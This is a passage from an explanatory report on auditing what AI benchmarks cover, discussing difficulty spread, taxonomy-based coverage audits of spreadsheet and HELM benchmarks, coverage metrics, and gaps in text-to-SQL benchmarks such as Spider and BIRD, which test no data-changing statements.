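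This argument assumes that the difficulty scale is the right one, because the average it preserves gives equal weight to equal lengths of that scale. Measuring difficulty by failure rates instead would keep the items in much the same order but change the distances between them, so items spread evenly on one scale would bunch up on the other.

Sun and colleagues tested whether benchmarks rank models better when their items are spread more evenly across difficulties. They removed items from eight mathematics benchmarks to even out the spread, then compared each benchmark's ranking of the 12 models with the models' average ranking on the other seven. The mean rank correlation rose from 0.890 to 0.930, while removing the same number of items at random gave 0.895. But one benchmark, Minerva-Math, accounted for about 60% of the improvement, with its correlation rising from 0.601 to 0.790, and three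 of the eight did not improve. Evening out the difficulties can evidently help a benchmark whose ranking disagrees with the others, but most of these rankings already agreed well.

### Difficult for which models?

The estimated difficulties describe how hard the items were for a particular set of models. Sun and colleagues repeated their estimates for the non-agent benchmarks 12 times, leaving out one model each time. The new difficulties had an average correlation of at least 0.97 with the originals on every benchmark, and the lowest single correlation was 0.91. The overall order of the items is therefore fairly stable, but a high correlation across hundreds of items does not show that a particular gap would stay in place.

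Twelve models is a small sample for estimating item difficulty. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that estimates from even tens or hundreds of models can be much less precise than those from the large samples used in human testing. Running the same 12 models more often does not solve this, because it adds no new test-takers. Estimates from 1,000 models are very stable. When Paquin and Jain (2026) split that many models into two random halves in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, the difficulties estimated from each half had a correlation of 0.992.

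Human judgments of difficulty are a poor substitute for estimates based on models' answers. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) estimated the difficulty of items in six datasets, using answers from more than 4,000 models for each dataset. These estimates mostly had little or no correlation with human measures such as school grade. The number of reasoning steps in a problem had a correlation of 0.49 with estimated difficulty on GSM8K but −0.08 on MATH. A teacher checking a benchmark for missing difficulty levels could easily find different gaps from the ones that matter for models.

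The rescaling also prevents the method from finding gaps below a benchmark's easiest item or above its hardest, because those items set the ends of the scale. A benchmark that is far too easy for current models could still show no large gap if its items are evenly spread. Because each benchmark has its own scale, a difficulty of 0.5 on AIME24 is not comparable to 0.5 on HumanEval.

### Do models improve at only one level of difficulty?

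If the one-parameter formula were exactly true, a model with higher ability would have a better chance on every item. Any real improvement would then show up somewhere on the benchmark, and changing the mix of difficulties could not reverse a ranking. Sun and colleagues use this formula to place items by difficulty, but the failures they warn about can occur only if models depart from it.

Kordi and colleagues divided each dataset into ten equal groups by difficulty and trained models on one group at a time. Accuracy usually improved most on groups of similar difficulty, and training sometimes lowered accuracy on groups that were much easier or harder. This shows that gains can be concentrated near the difficulty of the training items. But because each group contains a tenth of the dataset, it doesn't show that gains can be narrow enough to fall between two items of neighbouring difficulty.

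Sun and colleagues tested this more directly by training three models to improve around one gap in AIME24, AIME25 or AIME26. Scores on the original 30 problems rose by 0.1, 1.0 and 0.2 points, too little to distinguish from chance. After the team added one new problem inside each gap, the gains were 2.4, 3.7 and 3.4 points, all statistically detectable.

These figures imply that success on the added problem alone rose by about 72, 84 and 100 percentage points. In the last case, the model went from solving it in none of 32 attempts to solving it in all 32, while its average on the other 30 problems barely changed. The original benchmark missed this real change, but it looks more like a model learning to solve one type of problem than a general improvement at one level of difficulty.

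### One scale for different kinds of task

Two problems can be equally hard for different reasons, but a single scale gives them the same difficulty. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) suggests that one scale may suit language models better than it suits people, because these models all learn mainly by predicting internet text. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) treats a single ability number as an approximation and favours several dimensions for models tested on diverse tasks.

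Sun and colleagues tried models with two and three kinds of ability on 15 of their smaller benchmarks, but most of the calculations did not produce stable estimates, so they reasonably kept the simpler formula. Because most of these benchmarks had so few test-takers, this failure is weak evidence that only one kind of ability matters.

Paquin and Jain had enough models to separate two abilities on MMLU, one in science, technology and mathematics and one in the other subjects. The two were very highly correlated (0.965), but treating them as separate predicted models' answers better than treating them as one. The difference also affected which models a user would choose, since about 22% of the 50 models with the best scores in the scientific subjects would miss the top 50 on the aggregate score.

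A benchmark can therefore cover every level of difficulty without covering every kind of task. If the database company wrote lookups that ranged evenly from trivial to very hard, its benchmark would have a low mismatch and no large gap, but it would still contain no updates.

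## How is a taxonomy-based coverage audit done?

An auditor can see that the database company's benchmark has no updates only by comparing it with a list that includes them. A coverage audit makes that comparison in six steps:

1. State the claim that the score should support.
2. Find or build a taxonomy of the tasks that the claim covers.
3. Label each item with its place in the taxonomy.
4. Measure how much of the taxonomy the items cover.
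5. Compare the mix of items with the target distribution.
6. Report the gaps.

An audit starts with the claim the benchmark is meant to support, because that claim determines what counts as missing. A benchmark of clear, self-contained questions about Excel may have no important gaps if it is only meant to test whether a model can answer such questions. But if it is meant to test an assistant for office workers, it is missing the vague instructions they often give.

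### Why the list must come from outside the benchmark

If the auditor derived categories only from the company's items, the categories would be lookups and joins. Each would exist because some item belongs to it, so none could be empty and reveal a gap. A benchmark's own categories can be just as uninformative. The Verified version of SpreadsheetBench, a popular set of Excel tasks, has 400 tasks in three categories of 161, 142 and 97, according to GPT for Work's *We participated in SpreadsheetBench and scored 92.5%*. All three categories contain many tasks, but they don't show which kinds of spreadsheet work are missing.

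The list therefore has to draw on something else, such as a theory of the subject, a software manual, an official classification of occupations or records of what users ask for. Auditors can often borrow a published taxonomy, but they need to check its age and purpose. To classify benchmarks for European languages, Vintar and colleagues started from a 2023 catalogue by the AI Verify Foundation. It had not been updated since and left out aspects of language and culture that mattered for their purpose. They grouped all language tasks into one top-level category and added subcategories such as pragmatics, the area that GLUE missed.

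### HELM and its list of omissions

HELM, a suite of language-model tests from Stanford University, is an early example of building a benchmark from a taxonomy. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues observed that earlier suites were collections of datasets. They instead started with a taxonomy of what they wanted to evaluate, then chose the part they could feasibly test.

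One taxonomy describes each use of a model by its task, domain and language. The domain covers the kind of text, who produced it and when. For example, one use is answering questions in English about present-day clinical notes written by doctors.

Liang and colleagues had no theory that gave them a complete list of tasks, so they listed the standard tasks in each subject track of ACL 2022, a major conference on language processing. They removed tasks unsuited to English text-only models, such as translation and image captioning, and tasks that users rarely encounter directly, such as parsing sentences. They kept question answering, information retrieval, summarization, sentiment analysis and toxicity detection, and added a group of miscellaneous classification tasks.

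Anything in the taxonomy but not in the benchmark is then a known gap. HELM's first version had no clinical, financial, educational or customer-service text, no results broken down by speakers' age or social class, and no languages other than English. Liang and colleagues also admit that they dropped the task of turning data into text because they wrongly judged that users would not encounter it.

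Subtracting what a benchmark covers from a taxonomy finds only the gaps that the taxonomy lists. Stanford CRFM's *Language Models are Changing AI* (2022) names copywriting among the things HELM lacked. Copywriting was not a traditional research task, and the conference tracks would not have led anyone to it, although startups were already selling it as a product. Liang and colleagues concede that nobody can foresee the full range of tasks, because new technology creates uses that people had not considered.

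HELM also aimed to cover tasks, domains and languages separately, since testing every combination would have cost too much. Six tasks, five domains and four languages, for example, make 120 combinations. Six datasets could include every task, domain and language at least once while covering only six combinations, or 5%. An auditor who checked each dimension separately would report complete coverage. Liang and colleagues give detecting toxicity in text by members of marginalized groups as a case where the combination matters.

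A benchmark may cover a category with only a narrow dataset. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) considers HELM one of the better large benchmarks but points out that its only sentiment dataset consists of film reviews in English. A company that saw "sentiment analysis" marked as covered would learn little about how well a model reads complaints from its customers.

### Building a taxonomy of spreadsheet tasks

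Sometimes no suitable list exists. In *A Taxonomy and Taxonomy-Guided Benchmark Reduction for Spreadsheet Tasks*, Vasilescu, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) found that each spreadsheet benchmark had its own improvised categories. They built a taxonomy with help from the team developing Microsoft's Excel Agent, which does spreadsheet work from plain-language instructions.

They followed a method from Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann's 2013 paper, *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*. Nickerson and colleagues had surveyed 73 papers that proposed taxonomies, mostly in computing, and judged that nearly a third relied on intuition alone. In their method, researchers first decide what the taxonomy is for, then alternate between two kinds of cycle. In a top-down cycle, they propose dimensions from theory or experience and check them against real objects.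 In a bottom-up cycle, they examine a batch of objects, note properties that distinguish them and group these properties into dimensions.

Vasilescu and colleagues classified tasks from SpreadsheetBench and an internal Microsoft benchmark. They used only properties observable in the workbook or the instruction, because they could not see inside the agents. In a top-down cycle, they created a "type" dimension, then split it in two because it mixed the general kind of task with the specific operations involved. In a bottom-up cycle, they added a data cleanliness dimension after repeatedly finding tables with missing values.

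They also proposed file format as a dimension, then dropped it because nearly every task used an .xlsx workbook. That is sensible if the aim is to tell these tasks apart, but it could hide a gap, since SpreadsheetBench uses only .xlsx files by design. If an agent's users also work with other formats, an auditor should keep the dimension so that the audit shows the benchmark doesn't cover them.

Nickerson and colleagues list conditions for stopping work on a taxonomy. Some are objective, such as having examined all the objects or a representative sample, and having added, merged or split no categories in the last cycle. The rest are judgments about whether the taxonomy is concise, distinguishes the objects well, has a place for all of them, allows additions and helps explain what the objects are like.

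One of the objective conditions requires every category to contain at least one object, so researchers must either find an object for an empty category or delete the category. If the only objects are the benchmark's items, this rule would delete the empty categories that an audit is meant to find. An auditor can avoid this by including objects from elsewhere, such as real user requests, so that a category can stay in the taxonomy even if it contains no benchmark items. Gaps may also appear as empty combinations of categories. Nickerson and colleagues, who built a taxonomy of mobile apps, suggest that developers look for such combinations in it to get ideas for new apps.

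The finished spreadsheet taxonomy has 15 dimensions. Seven describe a table (for example, its size and header structure), three describe the workbook, and five describe the task. Judging the taxonomy concise enough was subjective, since 15 exceeds the "seven plus or minus two" dimensions that Nickerson and colleagues mention as a possible test of conciseness. Nickerson and colleagues aim only for a useful taxonomy and doubt that anyone can define the best one.

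Vasilescu and colleagues stopped developing their taxonomy when every task in their collection fit somewhere in every dimension. Because they had chosen the collection for convenience, this does not show that the taxonomy covers everything Excel users do. Auditors can test its coverage with new material. *Agentic Clustering* (2026) describes an automated version of this test, in which a program draws texts not used to build the taxonomy and tries to assign each one to a category. The program reports the share of texts it could not assign and its average confidence in the assignments to each category, from 1 (a forced guess) to 5 (an obvious fit).

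### Who labels the items, and how often are they wrong?

A program can read some labels directly from a workbook, such as the number of sheets or whether a table has merged cells. Other labels require interpretation, so Vasilescu and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4.1, assign them using a definition of each dimension and its permitted values. For example, the model rated how specific an instruction was from 1 (impossible to act on without clarification) to 5 (no room for interpretation).

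The kind of task was the hardest dimension to define, and they tried four approaches. A language model proposed themes from the wording of the instructions, which led to 12 types such as filtering and aggregation. A clustering method gave coarser groups, and they worried that it merged distinct tasks. Microsoft's product managers sorted tasks by the abilities an agent would need, which suited their product but might not suit others. Sorting by the purpose of the workbook grouped tasks with very different instructions. A benchmark could therefore have a gap under one scheme but not under another.

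One author then labelled a sample by hand, and a second reviewed the cases where the first disagreed with GPT-4.1. Some disputes involved nearly empty workbooks, whose purpose was unclear from the few filled cells. Others involved instructions with more than one part, such as highlighting the best value in each row, which could count as comparison or as formatting. GPT-4.1 also tended to put anything that didn't fit another category under "Formulas, Logic & Automation". Vasilescu and colleagues did not calculate a rate of agreement, so the size of the labelling error is unknown.

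Small labelling errors matter most in small categories. Suppose a benchmark has 912 items and none involves charts. If the labeller wrongly assigns 1% of the items to charts, the category will appear to have nine items and the audit will miss the gap. If the benchmark does have a few chart items, a labeller that overuses a catch-all category may move them there and create a false gap. Auditors can catch most errors of the first kind quickly by reading every item in the smallest categories. They need to read a sample from the largest categories to find the second kind.

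### What is in SpreadsheetBench?

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SpreadsheetBench*, collected 912 real questions from four Excel forums and blogs, in response to earlier benchmarks that relied on artificial questions and simple tables. Vasilescu and colleagues labelled the whole set and found that it was heavily skewed:

- **Kind of task:** More than 400 tasks fell under formulas, logic and automation, though the catch-all labels may have inflated this number. Lookup and filtering came next, with the low hundreds, and grouping and layout had only a handful each.
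- **Clarity:** Nearly all the instructions were well specified or very well specified.
- **Length:** Most tasks needed a few steps, typically three or four, and few needed seven or more.
- **Purpose of the workbook:** There were more than two dozen purposes, but data entry, financial management and data analysis dominated. Legal work and risk assessment had a few tasks each.

Much of this results from how Ma and colleagues built the benchmark. They kept only solved questions, dropped ambiguous ones and excluded questions about software-specific features such as buttons and forms. GPT-4 then condensed each discussion into a self-contained instruction, and annotators specified the exact cells for the answer. These steps make automatic scoring possible, but they also remove the vague requests that an office assistant would have to handle. Forum users probably also ask more about formulas that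 puzzle them than about routine work such as rearranging a sheet.

Vasilescu and colleagues also conclude, on weaker evidence, that SpreadsheetBench barely tests the cleaning of messy data. They left data cleanliness out of their analysis because they found it too hard to measure reliably, so they know roughly how many instructions ask for cleaning but not how many workbooks are messy. Ma and colleagues had asked annotators to add some awkward cases to the test files, such as cells that should contain a zero but are empty.

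An auditor can judge how much a skew matters by sorting a sample of real user requests into the same categories and comparing their mix with that of the benchmark tasks. Teams at Microsoft did this with usage data from the product and their internal benchmarks. Vasilescu and colleagues report that the teams identified kinds of tasks and workbook conditions that the benchmarks did not cover adequately, which shows that a product team found the method usable. They give no figures and do not name the categories, so outsiders cannot tell how large the gaps were.

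The paper suggests that teams could base their target weights on usage data, with extra attention to tasks where the agent fails or users try again. This would partly address the problem that people stop asking for things a model does badly, as long as the team looks at the data before those users give up.

### Measuring coverage

Suppose a benchmark has 200 items and an auditor's taxonomy has ten categories. Five categories contain 150, 30, 10, 5 and 5 items, and the other five are empty.

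The simplest measure of coverage is the share of categories with any items, which is 50%. This counts a category with five items the same as one with 150. Requiring at least ten items per category lowers coverage to 30%. The right minimum depends on how precise the per-category scores must be.

Normalised entropy measures how evenly the items are spread. If p is the share of items in each category and k is the number of categories, then

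normalised entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₖ ln pₖ)/ln k

Empty categories add nothing to the sum. The normalised entropy is 1 when every category has the same number of items and 0 when one category has them all. Here the sum is 0.835 and ln 10 is 2.303, so the normalised entropy is 0.36. A high value does not rule out gaps, because the value depends on which categories are on the list. SpreadsheetBench Verified, for example, has a normalised entropy of 0.98 across its three categories.

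All of these figures depend on where the auditor draws the boundaries. Suppose a second auditor thinks the five empty categories are similar and merges them into one. A third keeps them separate but divides the largest category into five equal parts. The benchmark has not changed, but the results have:

| | Original ten categories | Empty categories merged | Largest category divided |
|---|---|---|---|
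| Number of categories | 10 | 6 | 14 |
| Categories with any items | 50% | 83% | 64% |
| Categories with at least ten items | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| Normalised entropy | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| Target weight in categories with items | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The last row gives the total weight of the categories that have items, assuming that each of the original categories has 10% of the target weight. This total stays the same when categories are merged or divided, because the weight of the missing work does not change. For the database company, the total is 70%, since updates make up the other 30% of its queries. This is the most useful of the five rows when someone has a defensible set of weights, though it still counts a category with only a few items as covered.

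Even this measure can be misleading if an empty category is merged with a full one. If the company combined lookups and updates into "queries on a single table", its benchmark would appear to cover 100% of the target, although it would still contain no updates.

Counting items doesn't work for every property. *AgentAtlas* (2026) instead grades 15 agent benchmarks on six aspects of an agent's behaviour. A benchmark gets 0 if it does not test the aspect, 1 if its tasks may require the aspect but do not score it separately, and 2 if it scores the aspect directly. The middle grade helps find gaps in scoring. Nine of the 15 benchmarks got a 2 for tool use, but none did for efficiency.

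### Can an audit survive arbitrary boundaries?

As the table suggests, an auditor can get almost any single coverage percentage by choosing the categories. The audit is still useful because all three auditors would find that the benchmark has no items for the same five kinds of work. A list of what is missing is therefore better evidence than a percentage, and auditors should report it along with the number of items in every category.

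Auditors can make coverage percentages harder to manipulate by publishing their category definitions with examples of borderline items, so that other people can repeat the labelling and dispute particular boundaries. Reporting several measures of coverage lets readers see whether a high figure depends on the choice of measure. Auditors can also recalculate the results with other reasonable taxonomies. For example, if SpreadsheetBench has few layout tasks both when tasks are sorted by the wording of the instruction and when they are sorted by the abilities an agent needs, the gap probably isn't caused by the choice of categories.

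When a benchmark adds tasks to fill a gap, the number of tasks in each category matters. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) criticizes most earlier spreadsheet benchmarks for testing isolated operations, and adds whole business workflows. The leading model on it in March 2026 was Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 34.9% overall, 12% in debugging and 62.5% in visualization, according to the SpreadsheetBench website. These percentages fit a set of 321 tasks with only 24 in visualization, of which the model solved 15. With so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval for visualization runs from about 43% to 79%.

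### Choosing ten tasks out of hundreds

Vasilescu and colleagues also tested whether a taxonomy can help choose which tasks to run. After a new model arrived, one full run of Microsoft's benchmark took about four hours and cost roughly $1,000. The team wanted a small set of tasks whose results would predict the full score for each configuration (a combination of model, prompts, tools and safeguards).

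Their basic method adds one task at a time, always choosing the one that most improves the prediction. The chosen tasks can be very similar, so they also tried a variation that looks at the tasks that predict almost as well as the best one and picks whichever adds most to coverage of the taxonomy.

They measured coverage with a diversity score from 0 to 1, the average of a separate score for each dimension. For dimensions with one label per task, such as the workbook's purpose, they used normalised entropy. For those with several labels per task, they used the share of labels present. For numbers, such as table size, they used the range from smallest to largest value. Two tasks, one with a tiny table and one with a huge table, would therefore get full marks for size even with nothing in between. All these scores are relative to the labels in the full benchmark, so even a perfect diversity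 score does not show that the full benchmark covers every kind of task.

The clearest results come from 99 runs in which every configuration attempted the same 715 tasks. R² measures prediction accuracy as the share of the variation in full scores that the ten chosen tasks explain. An R² of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than guessing the average, and a negative value is worse than guessing the average.

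| Method of choosing ten tasks | Diversity | R², random split of runs | R², later runs predicted from all earlier ones | R², later runs predicted from recent ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best predictor each time | 0.649 | 0.689 | 0.379 | 0.472 |
| Near-ties broken by diversity | 0.815 | 0.731 | 0.493 | 0.496 |
| Near-ties broken at random | 0.588 | 0.626 | 0.275 | 0.324 |
| Diversity only | 0.820 | 0.490 | −0.014 | 0.067 |

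Using the taxonomy to break near-ties raised diversity from 0.649 to 0.815 and improved all three predictions. Vasilescu and colleagues think this is because always choosing the best predictor exploits coincidences in past results, and a more varied set depends on them less. Breaking near-ties at random made predictions worse, which suggests that the labels are informative despite the disputes over them. Choosing for diversity alone gave the worst predictions of the four methods, so covering the taxonomy was not enough.

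However, the 99 runs covered only 46 distinct setups. A random split can put runs of the same setup in both the training and test sets, which probably inflates the first R² column. All the data also came from one company.

Prediction across time was much less reliable in the larger set of logs, where many results were missing. In one test that used only recent history to choose ten tasks, R² was −1.24 without the taxonomy and −0.28 with it, both worse than guessing the average. When the team used all the earlier history instead, R² was slightly worse with the taxonomy (−0.32) than without it (−0.25). Vasilescu and colleagues recommend using a small set like this to compare configurations from the same period, and choosing a new set as the configurations change.

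## What do the standard text-to-SQL benchmarks leave out?

Text-to-SQL means turning a plain-language request into SQL, the standard language for working with databases. Given "How many employees are there in each department?" and a description of the database's tables, a model might write `SELECT department, COUNT(*) FROM employees GROUP BY department`. The usual scoring method runs the model's query and a reference query on the same database and counts the answer as correct if the results match.

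Two benchmarks, Spider and BIRD, have dominated the field. Spider (2018) has 10,181 questions about 200 databases, and BIRD (2023) has 12,751 questions about 95 larger ones. BIRD's paper, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs* (2023), says its databases keep the "dirty" values found in real data, so a model has to handle non-standard formats. People often treat the two benchmarks as covering the whole task. For example, the survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) says they evaluate "full SQL expressivity" and together cover the breadth of text-to-SQL challenges.

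But SQL can also add, correct and delete records, and neither benchmark tests whether a model can do any of these. The hypothetical database company's benchmark had the same gap.

### The taxonomy and the audit

At ByteDance, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) audited both benchmarks in *Beyond SELECT*. Their taxonomy has 42 categories in four dimensions, one describing what the user wants and three describing the SQL. They separate intent from SQL because the purpose of a request is often unclear from the finished query.

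| Dimension | Categories | Examples | Covered by Spider | Covered by BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core intent | 14 | Condition filtering, trend analysis, data change | 11 (0.79) | 12 (0.86) |
| Statement type | 5 | SELECT, INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE, ALTER | 1 (0.2) | 1 (0.2) |
| Syntax structure | 14 | Inner join, GROUP BY, UNION | 10 (0.71) | 8 (0.57) |
| Key action | 9 | Aggregate, JSON and window functions | 3 (0.33) | 8 (0.89) |

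The question about employees per department would have basic aggregation as its intent, SELECT as its statement type, GROUP BY as its structure and an aggregate function as its action. "Update the salary of employee John Doe to 60,000" is a data change and needs an UPDATE statement. Adding a column for bonuses is a structure change and needs an ALTER statement.

BIRD is newer and harder than Spider, and it covers eight of the nine actions, against Spider's three, but fewer of the syntax structures. Together, the two benchmarks cover only one statement type, SELECT, which reads data without changing it.

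BIRD has only SELECT statements, so the two intents it lacks must be data change and structure change. Spider lacks these two and one more. The same omission therefore appears twice in the table, as two missing intents and as four missing statement types. Together these make up six of Spider's 17 empty categories and six of BIRD's 13.

The finding about statement types is the most reliable part of the audit, because anyone can check it by searching the reference queries for words such as UPDATE. Other descriptions of the field agree. *Agentic-SQL Revisited* (2026) lists the operations in Spider, from single-table lookups to joins and set operations, and all of them read data. Labelling intents takes more judgment. A request for employees whose salaries fall below a threshold counts as a "business rule" in the taxonomy, but it could easily be labelled condition filtering.

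The score of 0.2 for statement types is more arbitrary because, like any coverage percentage, it depends on the choice of categories. The taxonomy omits CREATE, which makes new tables, and adding it would lower the score to 0.17.

### Did the gaps hide weaknesses?

An empty category means only that nobody has tested models there. To test them in the missing categories, Wang and colleagues built a set of 8,601 machine-written items that covers all 42 categories. For statements that change the database, they compare the database states that result from running the model's statement and the reference statement.

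They publish detailed scores for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, before and after training it on similar data. Before training, it solved 74.5% of the items overall. The table shows some of its lowest and highest category scores, with basic queries for comparison.

| Category | Dimension | Score before training |
|---|---|---|
| JSON functions | Action | 20.0% |
| Cross join | Structure | 40.0% |
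| UNION | Structure | 44.4% |
| Advanced statistics | Intent | 45.5% |
| Trend analysis | Intent | 53.1% |
| Window functions | Action | 55.2% |
| Basic query | Intent | 68.9% |
| Structure change | Intent | 70.4% |
| Data change | Intent | 79.1% |
| HAVING | Structure | 82.8% |

Neither benchmark tests data change or structure change. Of the 14 intents, the model scored highest on data change, and it scored about the same on structure change as on basic queries. If a company's workload were 70% basic queries and 30% data changes, a benchmark with only basic queries would understate this model's score by about 3 points. By contrast, in the earlier example of models X and Y, leaving out updates made both models look better than they were.

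Some of the lowest scores were in categories that the old benchmarks do contain. *Agentic-SQL Revisited* lists UNION, which merges the results of two queries, among Spider's operations. BIRD must include advanced statistics and trend analysis, since the only intents it lacks are the two that change the database. It also lacks only one action, so it must contain window functions, JSON functions, or both. Window functions do calculations such as ranking employees within each department, and JSON functions read values from nested text stored in a single cell.

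In these cases, the category more likely had too few items than none. Wang and colleagues note that both benchmarks represent some categories heavily and others sparsely. Spider has few UNION items, so a model could fail most of them without much effect on its aggregate score.

These results are a poor basis for guessing where a model is weak. A category that a benchmark omits may be easy, and one that it includes may hide a serious weakness. The results also come from one small model, and machine-written items may be easier or harder than real requests in the same category. Oddly, the model did worse on basic queries, which have no conditions, than on condition filtering (78.0%), so the categories evidently differ in more than the operation they are named after.

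### How many items are behind each score?

The test set is large, but some of its categories probably contain few items. Wang and colleagues report 291 items with window functions and 437 with common table expressions (named intermediate results). Samples of that size have margins of error of about 5 or 6 points. The paper gives no counts for advanced statistics, data changes or JSON functions, but the scores offer some clues.

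A small number of items can produce only certain percentages. The 45.45% for advanced statistics matches 5 out of 11 or 10 out of 22, the 53.12% for trend analysis matches 17 out of 32, and the 70.37% for structure change matches 19 out of 27. Only about 3% of two-decimal percentages match a fraction with a denominator of 32 or less, so three matches among the 14 intents suggest that these categories have only a few dozen items each. If the model solved 10 of 22 statistics items, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 27% to 65%. The 40% for cross joins, which pair every row of one table with every row of another, could be 2 out of 5, which would give an interval from 12% to 77%.

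The result for data changes is more reliable. A score of 79.10% requires at least 67 items, and with only 67 the interval would run from about 68% to 87%. The model may therefore be no better at data changes than at basic queries, but these items did not reveal a hidden weakness.

The JSON score of 20% could mean 1 correct answer out of 5, but the same model scored 43.95% after training, which is only possible with more than 150 items. The JSON weakness is therefore real, unless Wang and colleagues scored the two versions on very different sets of items.

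### How far can the audit be trusted?

Wang and colleagues say they based the taxonomy on an extensive analysis of business uses of text-to-SQL. Because the taxonomy came from outside Spider and BIRD, the audit could find categories that those benchmarks don't cover. But the business cases are unpublished, so nobody outside ByteDance can check whether they are typical or whether the taxonomy leaves out something common.

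The taxonomy also doesn't show how common each category is in real use. Wang and colleagues conclude that there are significant gaps between the benchmarks and real-world distributions, but they show only that categories are missing, not how much real work falls into them. The gap is large for the database company in the earlier example but doesn't matter to analysts who only read data. The new test set has the same limitation, because covering every category doesn't bring its mix of requests closer to the mix that users make.

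The coverage shares also count a category as covered even if it has only one item, and they measure each dimension separately. A benchmark could therefore include trend analysis and window functions but have no trend question that requires a window function.

The taxonomy leaves out some differences between tasks, such as the dialect of SQL, which varies between database systems. *Dial* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for the ten highest-paid employees. A query ending in `LIMIT 10` works in MySQL but fails in Oracle, which needs `FETCH FIRST 10 ROWS ONLY`. ByteDance's prompts asked for queries that run in SQLite, a lightweight system, so a model could do well in the sorting category and still produce queries that don't run on a company's own system.

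The taxonomy also has no dimension for how clear a request is, unlike the spreadsheet taxonomy of Vasilescu and colleagues. It will need additions as SQL changes. For example, *Spider 2.0-AIFunc* (2026) extends an existing benchmark to queries that use AI functions, and the ByteDance list has no category for them.

### Where text-to-SQL stands in 2026

The models in the audit date from 2024 and 2025, and scores have risen a lot since. *Putting Task Expertise into RL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, August 2026) reports that the top score on the BIRD leaderboard had risen to 82%, from just below 70% in 2024. Frontier models such as GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5 scored in the mid-80s. Human experts had scored 92.96%, and Zhu and colleagues trained a single model to exceed human-level accuracy.

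Many of the remaining errors on the older benchmarks come from flawed reference answers. *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation* (Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues, 2026) audited Spider, BIRD and a smaller benchmark, and traced more than two thirds of apparent failures to such answers. Correcting them would make the scores more accurate, but the benchmarks would still have no tasks that change data.

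Some newer benchmarks do include them:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Does it test changes to the database? |
|---|---|---|
| Spider 2.0-Snow | 547 | No, it compares query results |
| Spider 2.0-DBT | 68 | Yes, through projects that transform data |
| LiveSQLBench, first release | 270 | Yes, in 90 management tasks |
| BIRD-Interact, full set | 600 | Yes, in 190 data-management tasks |

*Spider 2.0* (Lei, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows how a gap can return after a benchmark's makers have dealt with it. It drew on business databases with hundreds of columns, and the answer to 78 of its 632 tasks was a transformed database. The makers also released simpler versions that accept only a SQL query and require no transformation, which made comparison with earlier methods easier. In May 2025, they withdrew the original version and moved the transformation tasks to a separate set of 68. The top score on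 the query-only Snow version has since reached 90.31%, according to XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* (2024) leaderboard, compared with 23.58% for an early agent built on OpenAI's o1-preview. This is rapid progress on difficult queries, but those queries only read data.

The BIRD Team describes *LiveSQLBench* (2025), which covers both reading and managing data, as the first benchmark with the full range of SQL. Six months after its release, Wang and colleagues said their work was the first to address a broader range of operations comprehensively. Neither was the first to go beyond reading, because a Chinese dataset from 2024, cited in *BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2025), was built for changing data as well as querying it.

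LiveSQLBench is much harder than BIRD. The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 70.9% on BIRD. On the first two releases of LiveSQLBench combined, it scored 39.4%, and Qwen2.5 Coder 7B scored only 8.2%. Qwen's 79% on ByteDance's data changes is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle data changes in a more demanding database.

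### Are data changes harder?

Results from BIRD-Interact suggest that the lower scores on LiveSQLBench are not due to the data changes missing from the standard benchmarks. Huo and colleagues built BIRD-Interact from LiveSQLBench tasks by making the requests ambiguous and adding a simulated user who answers the model's questions. Each task has two parts, and the table shows success on the first part when models worked as agents, deciding for themselves when to query the database or ask the user.

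| Model | Business intelligence (410 tasks) | Data management (190 tasks) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 15.6% | 58.4% | 29.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.9% | 53.7% | 27.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 11.5% | 41.6% | 21.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 41.6% | 20.3% |
| o3-mini | 12.2% | 36.3% | 19.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 10.5% | 31.6% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 8.1% | 24.7% | 13.3% |

Every model did roughly three to four times as well on data management as on business intelligence, which consists of analytical questions that only require reading data. Huo and colleagues explain that data-management operations tend to follow standard patterns that models can learn, while business questions depend on the logic of a particular field. These results, from larger models and different tasks, support the result from the small Qwen model.

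An easy category can still help distinguish models. Scores on data management span 34 points, while scores on business intelligence span only 8, because every model failed most of the business intelligence tasks. A read-only version of the benchmark would have put Claude Sonnet 4 ahead of GPT-5 by a single task, and o3-mini third instead of fifth. The reversal at the top is too small to be reliable, since GPT-5's 4.7-point lead on data management has a margin of error of about 10 points. But the gap between GPT-5 and Qwen3 Coder on data management is far larger than chance would explain, and a read-only test would have shown little of it.

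Some database changes are hard, however. Lei and colleagues found that their agent solved 12.8% of the transformation projects in the original Spider 2.0 and 23.2% of the other tasks. These projects often require several connected queries and an understanding of existing code, whereas changing one employee's salary takes a single statement. If an auditor put both kinds of task under "data change", a benchmark with only salary updates would appear to cover transformation projects too.

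## How much of people's work do agent benchmarks test?

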